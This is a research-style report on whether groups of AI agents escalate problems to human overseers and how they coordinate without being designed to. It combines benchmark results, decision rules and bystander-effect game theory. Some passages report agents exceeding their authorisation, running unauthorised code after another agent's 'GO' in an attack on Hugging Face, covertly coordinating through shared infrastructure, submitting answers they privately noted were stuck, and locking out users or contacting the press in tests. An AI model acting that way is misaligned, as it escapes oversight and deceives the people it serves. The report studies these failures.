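# Whether groups of AI agents call on human oversight, and how they come to coordinate without being told to

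## What escalation and emergent coordination mean in groups of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal someone gave it. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent asked to repair a program opens the files, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again until it treats the work as finished. Businesses use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, and some now put several agents on one job. Agents that nobody set up as a group also encounter one another in a shared calendar or codebase, or on a public message board.

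Groups of AI agents raise two questions: whether they contact a human when they should, and how they come to act together when nobody designed them to. The first matters because human oversight, meaning the ability of responsible people to learn what agents are doing and to change or stop it, depends partly on whether an agent that runs into trouble tells anybody. Even if each agent behaves well on its own, both questions remain open. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents".

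### What an agent sees and how its run ends

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into three parts. The language model does the planning. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. The scaffold adds particular tools and services, such as web access or memory. Together, these parts let the agent repeatedly plan, act and observe the outcome.

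Before each step, the model reads its context, a running record of the work that includes the agent's standing instructions, its task, its earlier output, the results of its tool calls and any messages from other agents. An order from the owner and a request from a stranger's agent can appear a few lines apart, and the model has to work out which one has authority. Agents can also lose track of important material as the context grows, which may include an instruction to report problems.

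An agent does not see what other agents are thinking. In the teams that Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues built for *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), each agent had its own context, and information passed between agents only through messages or files in a shared folder. If one agent works out that a result is dangerous and writes nothing down, the others have no way to know. This is also true of copies of a single model, because each running copy has its own context and counts as a separate agent.

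In the simplest case, a run ends when the model finishes its turn without calling another tool. In a team, that may only be a pause. The software that Srinivasan and colleagues wrote keeps a queue of tasks and messages for each agent, wakes an idle agent when something arrives, and closes the whole run when every queue is empty or the time is up. None of these endings involves a person unless the designer has arranged it. An agent can record a serious concern only in reasoning that nobody reads, then finish, go idle or run out of time.

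### Three kinds of group

Several agents form a multi-agent system when their actions affect one another, even if nobody built them to work together. They can interact through messages, structured requests from one program to another, or files that more than one agent can edit. Who set up these channels varies between groups and largely determines whom an agent can contact.

In a team with a coordinator agent, one agent assigns work to the others. Srinivasan and colleagues used a project-manager agent that read the task, split it into eight pieces and gave one to each of eight coder agents. The coders had no links to one another. In the basic version, the agents had no messaging. The manager steered the coders through its written instructions, and they all worked in one folder. A coder in a team like this can raise a concern by leaving a note in the folder or, where the designer provides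 a channel, by writing to the manager. The concern reaches a person only if the manager passes it on or the designer has given the coder a way to contact someone directly. Some coding products similarly launch worker agents for parts of a job. Reid and colleagues gathered from talks with a selection of companies in mid-2026 that designed coordination between agents was still rare outside coding products.

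Agents of different owners meet when a company's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, or when people send their agents to a common site. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) describes one such site on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People click a button to add their own agent, and the agents coordinate on a shared message board. An agent there can write to the other agents, but the person it can most easily reach is its own owner, through whatever chat window or approval step the owner has set up. To reach the people behind the other agents, it would have to go through those agents, or find an address and have a tool that can write to it. Some shared platforms have rules that all the owners have accepted, and someone who enforces them. On the open internet there may be nobody with authority over all the agents, so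 an agent may report a problem to an owner who has no power to fix it.

The remaining kind is parallel copies that their developer means to keep apart. A developer who trains or tests a model launches many copies at once, each on its own task in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most agents in the company's training and evaluation runs are supposed to stay isolated in this way, while a fraction of runs have tools for delegating work and sending messages. An isolated copy is meant to have no other agent to write to, and it may have no person to write to either, only a final answer and a log that staff may not read. But the copies often share infrastructure, and anything that one copy can write to and another can read can serve as a channel. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and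 collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents in an OpenAI test found one another in July 2026 through a shared store of software packages and went on to attack Hugging Face.

An owner can misjudge which kind of group it has. A company may control every agent at its help desk, but the group has mixed ownership once a customer sends an agent to ask for help.

### Escalation and the acts that resemble it

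Escalation means that an agent brings a problem or decision to a human with authority over the matter. In an invented example, a company has a team of agents pay its suppliers. A reader agent copies the details from each invoice, a checker compares the amount with the order, and a payer prepares the bank transfer. A coordinator assigns the work and sends a daily summary to the finance manager, the only one who may approve a change in a supplier's bank details. One morning, a forged invoice arrives with a new account number.

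The payer might refuse to prepare the transfer, but the finance manager does not hear about the refusal, and the coordinator can give the invoice to a different payer that raises no objection. Or the payer might stop without explanation, leaving the invoice unpaid. Either response could be sensible. OpenAI is extending its use of training rewards for models that stop safely, or ask for clarification, when a task turns out to be broken. But a silent stop does not alert anyone who can deal with the forgery. If the payer restores the old account number without telling anyone, the money is safe, but the manager does not learn that somebody is forging invoices.

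Asking a user to clarify comes closer to escalation. Suppose the reader agent asks the clerk who uploaded the invoice whether a smudged figure is a 3 or an 8. It needs this information to carry on. If it asks the finance manager whether the new account is genuine, that question is an escalation, because the manager has the authority to decide the matter.

Researchers differ on whether to call a report from one agent to another "escalation". In one arrangement that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, coders had to "escalate" any safety concern to the project manager, which was also an agent. Under the definition above, such a report counts as escalation only once the manager passes it on to a human, because until then the concern stays within the group.

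Monitors are programs that watch what agents do or read their written reasoning, and alert staff. If a monitor catches the odd transfer, the finance manager knows as much as if an agent had told her, and human oversight has worked. But the agents did nothing to alert her, and she would have learned nothing if the monitor had been off. A researcher who counted monitor alerts as escalations would credit the agents with a readiness to report that they may not have.

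### Four steps that must all succeed

An escalation helps only if an agent notices the problem, takes responsibility for raising it, and has a way to reach a person, and if that person then acts. The invoice team can fail at any of these steps.

A group of agents may never notice that the account number on an invoice differs from the one in the supplier's record. The reader looks only at invoices, the checker looks only at amounts, and the payer receives the new number without its history, so no agent ever has both numbers in its context. Srinivasan and colleagues point out the same weakness in software teams, where agents that each own one module may never run the assembled program and so never see it fail.

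Even if the checker sees both numbers, it may reason that bank details are the payer's job and pass the invoice on with the note "amount correct". Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of a group member to act less on a problem because others could act instead.

A checker that tries to raise the matter also needs a way to reach a person. Its only messaging tool reaches the coordinator, whose daily summary has room only for the number of invoices and the total paid, so the summary omits the warning. Agents can also lose their link to a person during a run. Reid and colleagues describe worker agents that keep running after someone has shut down the agent that launched them. If that agent was their only link to a person, the workers can no longer reach one.

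Finally, the warning may arrive and change nothing. The finance manager receives it as her sixtieth query of the day and approves it along with the others. Reid and colleagues list well-studied reasons for such lapses, including a habit of trusting automated output and fatigue from repeated approval requests. They add that reviewers need the power to halt or reverse an action as well as to approve it. An alert can also fail when staff investigate it and judge it minor. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of suspicious activity by its agents on June 27, 2026, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. That alert was not an escalation, because it came from a monitor rather than an agent, but an agent's own report would have depended on the same kind of human judgement.

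Because every step has to succeed, the chance of overall success is a product:

P(success) = P(notice) × P(take it on, given notice) × P(route, given both) × P(person acts, given all three)

If each of the four steps has a 0.9 chance of success, the overall chance is about 0.66, so about one problem in three goes unanswered even though each step usually works. The overall chance also can't exceed that of the weakest step. If the manager acts on half of the warnings that reach her, no improvement in the agents can raise the total above one half. Adding agents to a group may make it more likely that one of them notices a problem, but it may also make each agent more likely to leave the problem to the others.

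The first two steps, "notices" and "takes it on", can describe an agent's output without making claims about its inner life. Reid and colleagues use "plans" in this way, to mean that an agent produces output which people would associate with planning if a human had produced it. Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read each agent's transcript and mark whether the agent had observed a harmful outcome, and whether it then tried to fix the problem, passed responsibility to another agent or explained the harm away. The model had to quote the transcript in support of any behaviour it marked as present. This method makes the steps countable, but it misses anything that an agent registered without putting it into words.

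### Emergent coordination

Emergent coordination is joint behaviour that arises from the agents' interaction and that no designer or instruction specified. Suppose one agent in the invoice team starts putting HOLD in front of the file names of doubtful invoices. The other agents see the word, leave those files alone and begin to use it themselves. The team now has a rule that nobody wrote, because each agent adjusted to what the others were doing.

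The division of work in that team, by contrast, is designed teamwork, because the company gave the reader and the payer their roles. A single team can have both designed and emergent coordination, since a designer may provide a channel without specifying everything the agents do with it. In one version of their experiments, Srinivasan and colleagues gave the team a group chat. The chat brought some improvement in safety on one task with two of the more capable models. They suggest that emergent coordination may have helped, so the term does not imply harmful behavior.

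Agents' behaviour can also look coordinated when they have had no contact. For example, twenty copies of the checker on separate machines might all reject invoices for round sums. Their shared model and instructions are enough to explain the match, and they would continue even if every link between them were cut. The HOLD habit is different because a new agent would never pick it up without seeing the shared folder.

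Reid and colleagues use a wider term, emergent behaviour, for anything that arises from interaction and no single agent shows in isolation. An error that grows as it passes from agent to agent would qualify, but it would not be coordination, because the agents' actions do not fit together towards anything.

### Why the two questions belong together

The HOLD habit keeps the company's money safe but leaves the forged invoice in a folder that only agents read. The agents have dealt with their doubt among themselves, and the finance manager still does not know about the invoice. This suggests the hypothesis that agents may turn to one another, when they can, instead of to a human.

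It is plausible because another agent is often the nearest source of help and may answer within seconds, while the route to a person can be slow or missing. Another agent's reply can also settle a doubt that an agent would otherwise have taken to a human. OpenAI gives an example from the July 2026 attack. An agent had held back from running unauthorised code on an outside company's system, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". OpenAI picked this case out of a very large record, and it does not show that the agent would have asked a person if no other agent had been there.

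Working in a group could also make escalation more likely. A second agent might spot a problem the first one missed, urge the first to report a problem, or be able to contact a human when the first cannot. In the invoice team, escalation would be more likely if the coordinator's summary had room for doubtful cases.

A low count of reports from a group would not distinguish between these possibilities, because single agents may report just as rarely. The test has to keep the model, the problem and the way to reach a person the same, and vary only whether the agents can communicate with one another. If agents that can communicate report to a person as often as those that can't, the hypothesis is wrong. If they report less often, a record of each of the four steps would help to show whether communication made them less willing to raise the problem or let them raise it with one another instead.

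## When an agent should contact a human, and how often single agents do

Sending few reports is a fault only if the agents should have sent more. The usual standard for judging this weighs the burden of asking a human against the harm that asking can prevent.

### The cost rule

Suppose the payer agent in the invoice team has a transfer ready and sees that the account number is new. Call the chance that paying causes harm p, and the loss in that case L. If the agent pays without asking, the company's expected loss is p × L. If it asks the finance manager first, the company bears a cost c for her time and the delay. She will not catch every forgery. If h is the chance that she prevents the harm, an expected loss of p × L × (1 − h) remains after asking. The agent should therefore ask when

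c + p × L × (1 − h) < p × L

Subtracting the remaining loss from both sides gives the short form of the rule. The agent should contact a human when

p × L × h > c

With a loss of $500, an h of 0.8 and a cost of $10 per question, asking and going on cost the same on average when p = 10 / (500 × 0.8), or 2.5%. At a risk of 5%, going on costs the company $25 on average, while asking costs $15, including $5 of harm that the manager fails to stop. At a risk of 1%, going on costs $5 and asking costs $11, so the agent should make the payment.

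An agent can fail to make a request it should have made, or make one needlessly. At a risk of 20%, each missed request costs $70 on average, while a question about an invoice that carries no risk wastes $10. A test has to count both errors, because an agent could avoid the first by always asking and the second by never asking. Even an agent with good judgement will ask many questions that turn out to be unnecessary. For example, it should ask about every invoice with a risk just over 2.5%, although about 39 in 40 of them are genuine.

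The threshold depends heavily on h, the manager's chance of preventing the harm. If h drops from 0.8 to 0.2, the threshold rises to 10%. If she approves everything unread, h is zero and no risk is high enough to justify asking her. The company then needs to fix its oversight, because an agent that stopped asking would only hide the problem.

Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh write in *The Oversight Fallacy* that, to prevent harm, a person needs to understand the system, see what it is doing, have control over it, and be able to step in early enough. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where human workers could make up for the AI agent's technical limits, though this took extra time. But when they took over after a customer had already become upset, ratings ended 0.928 points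 below those of comparable chats that humans had handled throughout.

People also give incomplete answers. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Koutsopoulos, Zhao and Zhou, 2026), 19 people responded to agents that were drawing up plans such as staff schedules. After an incorrect plan, 43% of the human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from a simulated user. Most tests of how agents ask questions use a simulated human, who is probably more helpful than the people agents would meet at work.

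### Where the rule comes from

The engineer C. K. Chow published an early version of the rule in 1957, for machines that read printed characters. His machine could reject a character instead of guessing, which statisticians call the reject option. The best policy was to reject a character whenever the probability of its most likely reading fell below a threshold, which depended on how bad an error was compared with a rejection. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970.

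*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same kind of threshold for agents. In the notation above, an agent should hand over a decision when its confidence in its own answer is below 1 − c/L. With the invoice figures, that threshold is 98%, slightly above the 97.5% that corresponds to a 2.5% risk, because the paper's model leaves out the chance that the human fails to prevent the harm.

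Research on "learning to defer" adds the human's abilities to the calculation. David Madras and colleagues in 2018, and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag in 2020, trained classifiers together with a rule for passing cases to an expert, so the system could keep cases the expert handled poorly. In effect, h varies from case to case.

A person who takes over a decision can also get it wrong when the agent would have got it right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a formula that accounts for this. In the paper, a junior agent passes work to a senior agent rather than to a human, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose the finance manager decides every referred invoice afresh and is right 80% of the time. Referring an invoice then costs $10 plus a 20% chance of losing $500, an expected total of $110, so the agent should refer it only when its own risk of error is above 22%. The threshold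 was 2.5% when she only checked for forgeries and never blocked a genuine payment.

The agent may also be able to find the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats the cost of a question as a fee for the human's answer plus the cost of waiting for it. If the fee is $4 and a three-hour wait costs $2 an hour, asking costs $10. Another $1 search is worth making while it has more than a 10% chance of success. As searches fail, that chance declines, and eventually the agent should ask the human.

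### Poor estimates, permanent actions and limits of authority

In most deployments, the agent itself estimates p. An agent is well calibrated if, among the actions it gives a 5% chance of going wrong, about 5% do go wrong. If it estimates the risk at 1% when it is really 5%, it doesn't ask a human, and the company loses an extra $10 per invoice on average.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the decision to a human. In most runs it also received a sentence stating how accurate a simple statistical rule was in that kind of case. By comparing choices with and without that sentence, the researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of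 model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its estimates were as much as 38 percentage points too low on loans and as much as 27 too high on toxic comments, which makes a threshold of 2.5% almost meaningless.

The models also differed in how much risk they would accept. GPT-5-mini handed over half of its decisions when the stated accuracy was about 53%, whereas GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Larger models were sometimes more cautious than smaller ones in the same family and sometimes less. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer carried four times the penalty of asking barely changed its share of correct choices, from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended reasoning raised it to 78.8%, and the same combination took GPT-5-mini from 64.7% to 87.1%. Training Qwen on worked calculations made its scores almost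 perfect, even on a type of decision it had not trained on. But when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the sentence that stated the accuracy, the trained model fell to about 84%, because it had learned the arithmetic of the rule but had to make up its own estimates of p.

The rule compares asking with going on as if the agent faced that choice only once. In a longer task, an agent can take an action that nobody can undo before it has looked at the evidence that would have made it ask, and h is then close to zero. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found seven models that cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. An easy precaution is to check the instructions before cancelling anything.

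Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One version of each pair was sound, and the other contained a single change that gave the agent reason to refuse or ask for clarification. The models acted correctly on 80.6% of the sound versions but held back correctly on only 59.1% of the changed ones. In another 17.8% of runs on the changed versions, they took no harmful action but did not tell the user that anything was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, the highest share of any model. The models were no more careful when a task would change a file, a booking or an account. They held back correctly on 58.5% of those tasks and on 61.8% of tasks that asked only for information.

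An agent that lacks the authority to act must ask a human, regardless of the calculation. Only the finance manager may approve a change of bank details, so the payer must ask her even if it is 99.9% sure that the new number is genuine. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In one, a user asks the agent to read a forum for help with a programming error, and the agent posts a reply from the user's account. The agents in the tests were able to take the forbidden action, but they could also ask a simulated user questions. They overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs across four models. The rate was almost the same at the low reasoning effort setting (19.3%) as at the high one (19.1%).

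The agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of the runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. The agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they asked and 21.6% of the runs where they didn't. The difference persisted after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, software, reasoning effort and type of task, but they did not assign agents at random to ask, so whatever makes an agent ask in a particular case may also make it more careful in general. An agent could complete any of the tasks within its instructions, often without asking a question, so the 31.8% is not a success rate.

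Permission can also lapse before the agent acts on it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 published security advisories about three agent products. In 12, the user's approval had not covered what the agent did, and in five, the facts behind the approval had changed. If the finance manager approves a payment at nine and withdraws her approval at ten, an agent that pays at eleven acts without authority even though it asked properly.

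### What agents do when they can ask

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether an agent asks a human for help. Trinh and colleagues took 300 programming and database tasks that leading models could usually solve, and removed or muddled three to five essential pieces of information in each. One database task asked for the number of "quick" pit stops without defining quick. The agent could question a simulated human, a language model that supplied the missing fact if a question addressed it and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. They measured missed requests by recall, the share of gaps that the agent asked about successfully, and needless requests by precision, the share of its questions that addressed a real gap.

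| Model | Recall, database | Precision, database | Recall, programming | Precision, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

On programming tasks, every model failed to ask about more than 60% of the gaps. Success rates fell even further. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information and 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. That drop partly reflects the test's design, because a single unresolved gap fails a task. Recall is therefore the better guide to how often agents ask.

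The benchmark's combined score gives precision and recall equal weight. The cost rule would give recall more weight, because a missed request may cost fifty times as much as a needless one. An agent that asked as often as the invoice example requires would score badly on precision.

Some of the failures came from not noticing a gap. The two GPT models mostly went ahead on a wrong belief, and having someone to ask hardly changed what they did. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed the problem but failed to raise it. In 45% of the runs that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

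Training helped with both errors. Trinh and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, for each question that addressed a real gap and penalised it for irrelevant or repeated ones. Its recall and precision rose on tasks it had not seen, and training on database work also improved its questions about programming. On Scale AI's public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Opus 4.7 solves 27.7% of all tasks and Opus 4.6 solves 24.3%, a difference within the margin of error. The leaderboard does not cover newer models, including the leading ones of autumn 2026.

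A model that asks more questions may not ask about the right things. Koutsopoulos and colleagues planted facts in their planning tasks that changed the best plan, along with similarly worded facts that did not. Depending on the setup, agents uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't.

Data from real use come mainly from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, behind 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. The study couldn't measure how often the agent should have asked but didn't,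 because nobody had marked the moments when asking was right. Claude itself also classified the sessions by difficulty and the stops by reason, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments.

Most of this evidence concerns agents that lack something they need to finish the job. An agent that finds a forged invoice can finish without telling anyone, so how often agents ask for missing facts may be a poor guide to how often they report trouble. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested reporting more directly. They placed a model in a small team where a scripted teammate falsified or hid a result and asked the model to go along. The model passed if it reported the facts to the person accountable for the result. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100%, while the open-weight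 model gpt-oss-120b scored 38%. The leading models evidently can report misconduct when a colleague presents them with it, but these tests did not require them to find it among thousands of routine records.

### Reporting wrongdoing to outsiders

An agent that finds fraud could also write to a regulator, the police or a journalist without being asked. Anthropic started a public argument about this in May 2025 when it published the system card (a document describing a model's tests and risks) for its model Claude Opus 4. In some tests, the company gave the model a way to send email, an instruction to take initiative, and evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. The model sometimes locked the users out of their systems or wrote to the authorities and the press.

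The case for allowing such reports is strongest when the overseer is the wrongdoer. If the finance manager forged the invoice herself, asking her about it has an h of zero, and the people she is defrauding have nobody else to protect them. Many countries protect employees who report serious crimes to the authorities, and it seems odd to build an agent that would see the same crime and not report it.

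Opponents answer that an agent usually sees only part of the evidence and has few ways to check it. An apparent payment to a fake supplier may be an authorised test of the company's controls, and an outsider could plant documents for the agent to find in order to start an investigation. Even a small error rate can produce many false accusations when agents handle many tasks. Suppose one task in 10,000 involves fraud, and the agent detects every case but wrongly sees fraud in one honest task in 1,000. Over a million tasks, it would make 100 justified accusations and about 1,000 false ones. An accused person can't easily recover from a false report, and few authorities have procedures for handling accusations from software.

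Much of the disagreement is therefore about how reliable agents' judgement is and whether institutions can check what agents report. Someone can favour outside reporting in principle but oppose it for current systems. Anthropic takes roughly this position in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, where it tells the model to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now.

When an agent contacts its own overseer, it leaves the decision with the person who has authority over it. A false alarm takes a few minutes of the finance manager's time, and she can check the order history or phone the supplier before anyone is harmed. An agent that writes to the police has itself decided to take the matter outside the company, usually without the authority to do so, and nobody can take the accusation back. An agent may therefore have enough suspicion to justify contacting its overseer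 but far too little to justify contacting the police.

An agent that suspects the manager herself is dishonest can refuse to prepare the transfer and explain why. A company can also give its agents a second contact, such as an internal auditor, so that they can report the manager without going outside their authority.

### What the rate for one agent predicts about several

If a single agent contacts a human about a given problem with probability r, the probability that at least one of n agents does so is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, assuming each faces the problem and decides independently with that same probability. With r at 0.3, near the recall of several models on programming tasks, the probability is 76% for four agents and 94% for eight. Larger groups are also more likely to make needless requests. If each agent has a 5% chance of making one, a group of eight has a 34% chance of making at least one,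 which adds work for whoever reads the reports.

The calculation is too optimistic when agents tend to miss the same problems. In 16 of the pairs tested by Liu and colleagues, nearly every model completed the sound version, but at most one of the 17 correctly held back on the faulty version. If the models had held back independently at their average rate of 59%, the chance of so few doing so on a given task would have been below one in 100,000. Copies of one model probably share even more of their mistakes. Suppose an agent reports 60% of the problems of one kind and none of another, and the two kinds are equally common. It still reports 30% of problems on average, but a group of eight copies will report only about half of them, because no copy recognises the second kind.

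At the extreme, the agents behave identically, and the group's chance of contacting a human is r. The chance can also be r if the agents divide the work and only one sees the problem, and it can be lower than r if none sees enough to recognise it. But if every agent has the same evidence and the same way to reach a person as an agent working alone, shared blind spots cannot bring the group's chance below r. A lower chance would mean that being in the group had made each agent less likely to report.

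## Why each member of a group may leave the report to another

People are less likely to report an emergency when they believe others know about it too. Psychologists call this the bystander effect, and diffusion of responsibility is one of their explanations for it. Economists make a similar prediction by comparing the burden of reporting with its benefit, without assuming anything about guilt or embarrassment. The economic explanation is easier to apply to AI agents, but it also makes assumptions that language models may not meet.

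### The seizure experiment

In 1964, a New York newspaper reported that 38 people had witnessed a murder and done nothing to help. The story was later discredited, but it prompted a laboratory experiment. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) tested whether the number of bystanders affects how a person responds to an emergency. Each student sat alone in a room and discussed the problems of college life with other participants over an intercom. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to stammer, choke and plead for help. His voice and all the others the student heard were recordings. The researchers varied how many other people the student thought were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and tell the assistant at the end of the corridor.

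| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported before the fit ended | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who thought she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were listening. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance alone would rarely produce differences this large.

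The students' task resembled escalation, because they only had to tell someone in charge, not treat the man. They also couldn't see or hear how the other listeners were reacting, much as an agent can't see another agent's context.

The victim needs only one person to act, so Darley and Latané also calculated the chance that at least one listener would report. They used the same formula as for a group of agents, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is now the lower rate of a person who knows that others are present. With the rates in the table, the chance that someone reports before the fit ends is 85% for one listener, 85% for two and 84% for five. But five listeners took longer than one. After 45 seconds, a lone listener would have reported about half the time, while no one in a group of five would have reported.

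Diffusion of responsibility can therefore make each agent less likely to report a problem without making the group less likely to report it. If a lone agent reports a problem 30% of the time, a group of eight agents acting independently is less likely to report it only if each agent's rate falls below 4.4%.

### Why people hold back, and how often someone helps anyway

Darley and Latané suggested that listeners share both the responsibility for helping and any blame for failing to, so each feels less pressure to act. A listener can also assume that someone else has already gone for help. *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) describes two other explanations that psychologists commonly give. People unsure whether anything is wrong look at how others are reacting, and if everyone is doing the same, each takes the others' calm as a sign of safety. People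 also fear that others will judge them for raising a false alarm.

Over the intercom, the students could not see whether the others were calm, but they could still fear being judged. Darley and Latané thought the students were torn between guilt at doing nothing and worry about making fools of themselves. Many of those who never reported had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not affected what they did. Anyone relying on these accounts would have missed the effect of the other listeners, and a search of agents' written reasoning for phrases like "someone else will handle it" could miss a similar effect.

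Outside the laboratory, somebody usually helps. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of public conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander helped in nine out of ten cases, and typically three or four did, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019). The footage came from inner-city areas with many bars and nightclubs, and alcohol may have made some bystanders less cautious, according to PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10*. The result is compatible with the seizure experiment, because someone in a crowd may still help even if each person is less likely to. People in the street can also see whether anyone has stepped in, which the students could not.

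Campos-Mercade compared people acting alone with people in groups, using a game in which help was clearly needed. A "victim" began each round with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander paid 4 points to stop the loss. Each victim had one, two or four bystanders, who chose in advance how long to wait before paying. Of those acting alone, 61% chose to pay immediately, compared with 18% in pairs and 11% in groups of four. The share who chose never to pay rose much less, from 25% to 35%. Campos-Mercade concludes that most bystanders still felt responsible but hoped someone else would pay first. Still, victims received help in 75% of rounds with one bystander, 93% with two and 98% with four.

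### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Diekmann (1985) had already described this kind of waiting as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. For example, suppose a street has lost its electricity, and one phone call to the power company is enough to restore it. Having the power back is worth B to every household, and whoever calls loses c, which is smaller than B, by making the call. A household does better to call if it expects nobody else to, and to wait if it expects a neighbour to call.

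If exactly one household calls and the rest wait, none has a reason to change. But any household could be the one that calls, and neighbours who can't talk have no way to choose which. That leaves the symmetric equilibrium, in which each household calls with the same probability and none could do better by changing its own.

Let q be the probability that a household stays silent, and N the number of households. A household that calls gets B − c. A household that stays silent gets B unless all N − 1 others stay silent too, so on average it gets B × (1 − q^(N−1)). If calling paid more, every household would call, and each could then save the cost by staying silent. If silence paid more, nobody would call, and each would then gain by calling. In equilibrium, the two must be equal:

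B − c = B × (1 − q^(N−1))

This simplifies to q^(N−1) = c/B, so each household stays silent with probability q = (c/B)^(1/(N−1)). The probability that all N stay silent is

q^N = (c/B)^(N/(N−1))

If a call costs a tenth of what it gains for each household, the results are as follows.

| Households | Chance that a given household calls | Chance that nobody calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% |
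| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

As the street grows, each household becomes less likely to call, and the extra households don't make up for this. The chance that nobody calls rises towards c/B, or 10%. Each household gets B − c on average, the same as it would get by always calling.

Real groups do better than the theory predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that people volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that groups without any volunteer became rarer. A model that adds some randomness to people's choices could explain this. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested groups of three to about 100 and found that the rate of volunteering did not consistently rise or fall as groups grew.

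### When the agents share one goal

The households stay silent because each would like another to pay. The same failure can occur even when every agent in a group wants exactly the same thing. An agent in the invoice team, for example, has no money of its own to save, and if its developer has trained it well, it acts in the company's interest. The derivation that follows is this report's own, not Diekmann's.

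Suppose N agents have all noticed the same suspicious invoice, and none can tell whether another is reporting it. The chance of forgery is 25%, the loss would be $500, and the finance manager prevents the harm 80% of the time, so the first report saves the company B = $100 on average. Every report, including a duplicate, takes c = $10 of her time. The agents have only one payoff between them, which is the company's gain. Since nothing distinguishes one agent from another, they all follow the same rule and stay silent with the same probability q. The company's average gain is then

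V(q) = B × (1 − q^N) − c × N × (1 − q)

The first term is the value of at least one report and the second is the cost of all of them. The slope of V with respect to q is cN − BNq^(N−1), which falls as q rises, so V is highest where the slope is zero:

c × N = B × N × q^(N−1)

N cancels, leaving q^(N−1) = c/B, the same condition as before. The probability that nobody reports is again (c/B)^(N/(N−1)). The two versions give the same result because an agent's report always subtracts c from the payoff and adds B only if everyone else stays silent, whether the agent or the company receives the benefit.

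With ten agents, even the best shared rule leaves 7.7% of such invoices unreported, and the company gains about $70 on average. If all ten always reported, the reports would cost the whole $100. If the company names one agent to report, it gains $90 and no such invoice goes unreported. Training the agents to care more about the company would not help, because they already do as well for it as they can without a way to choose who reports.

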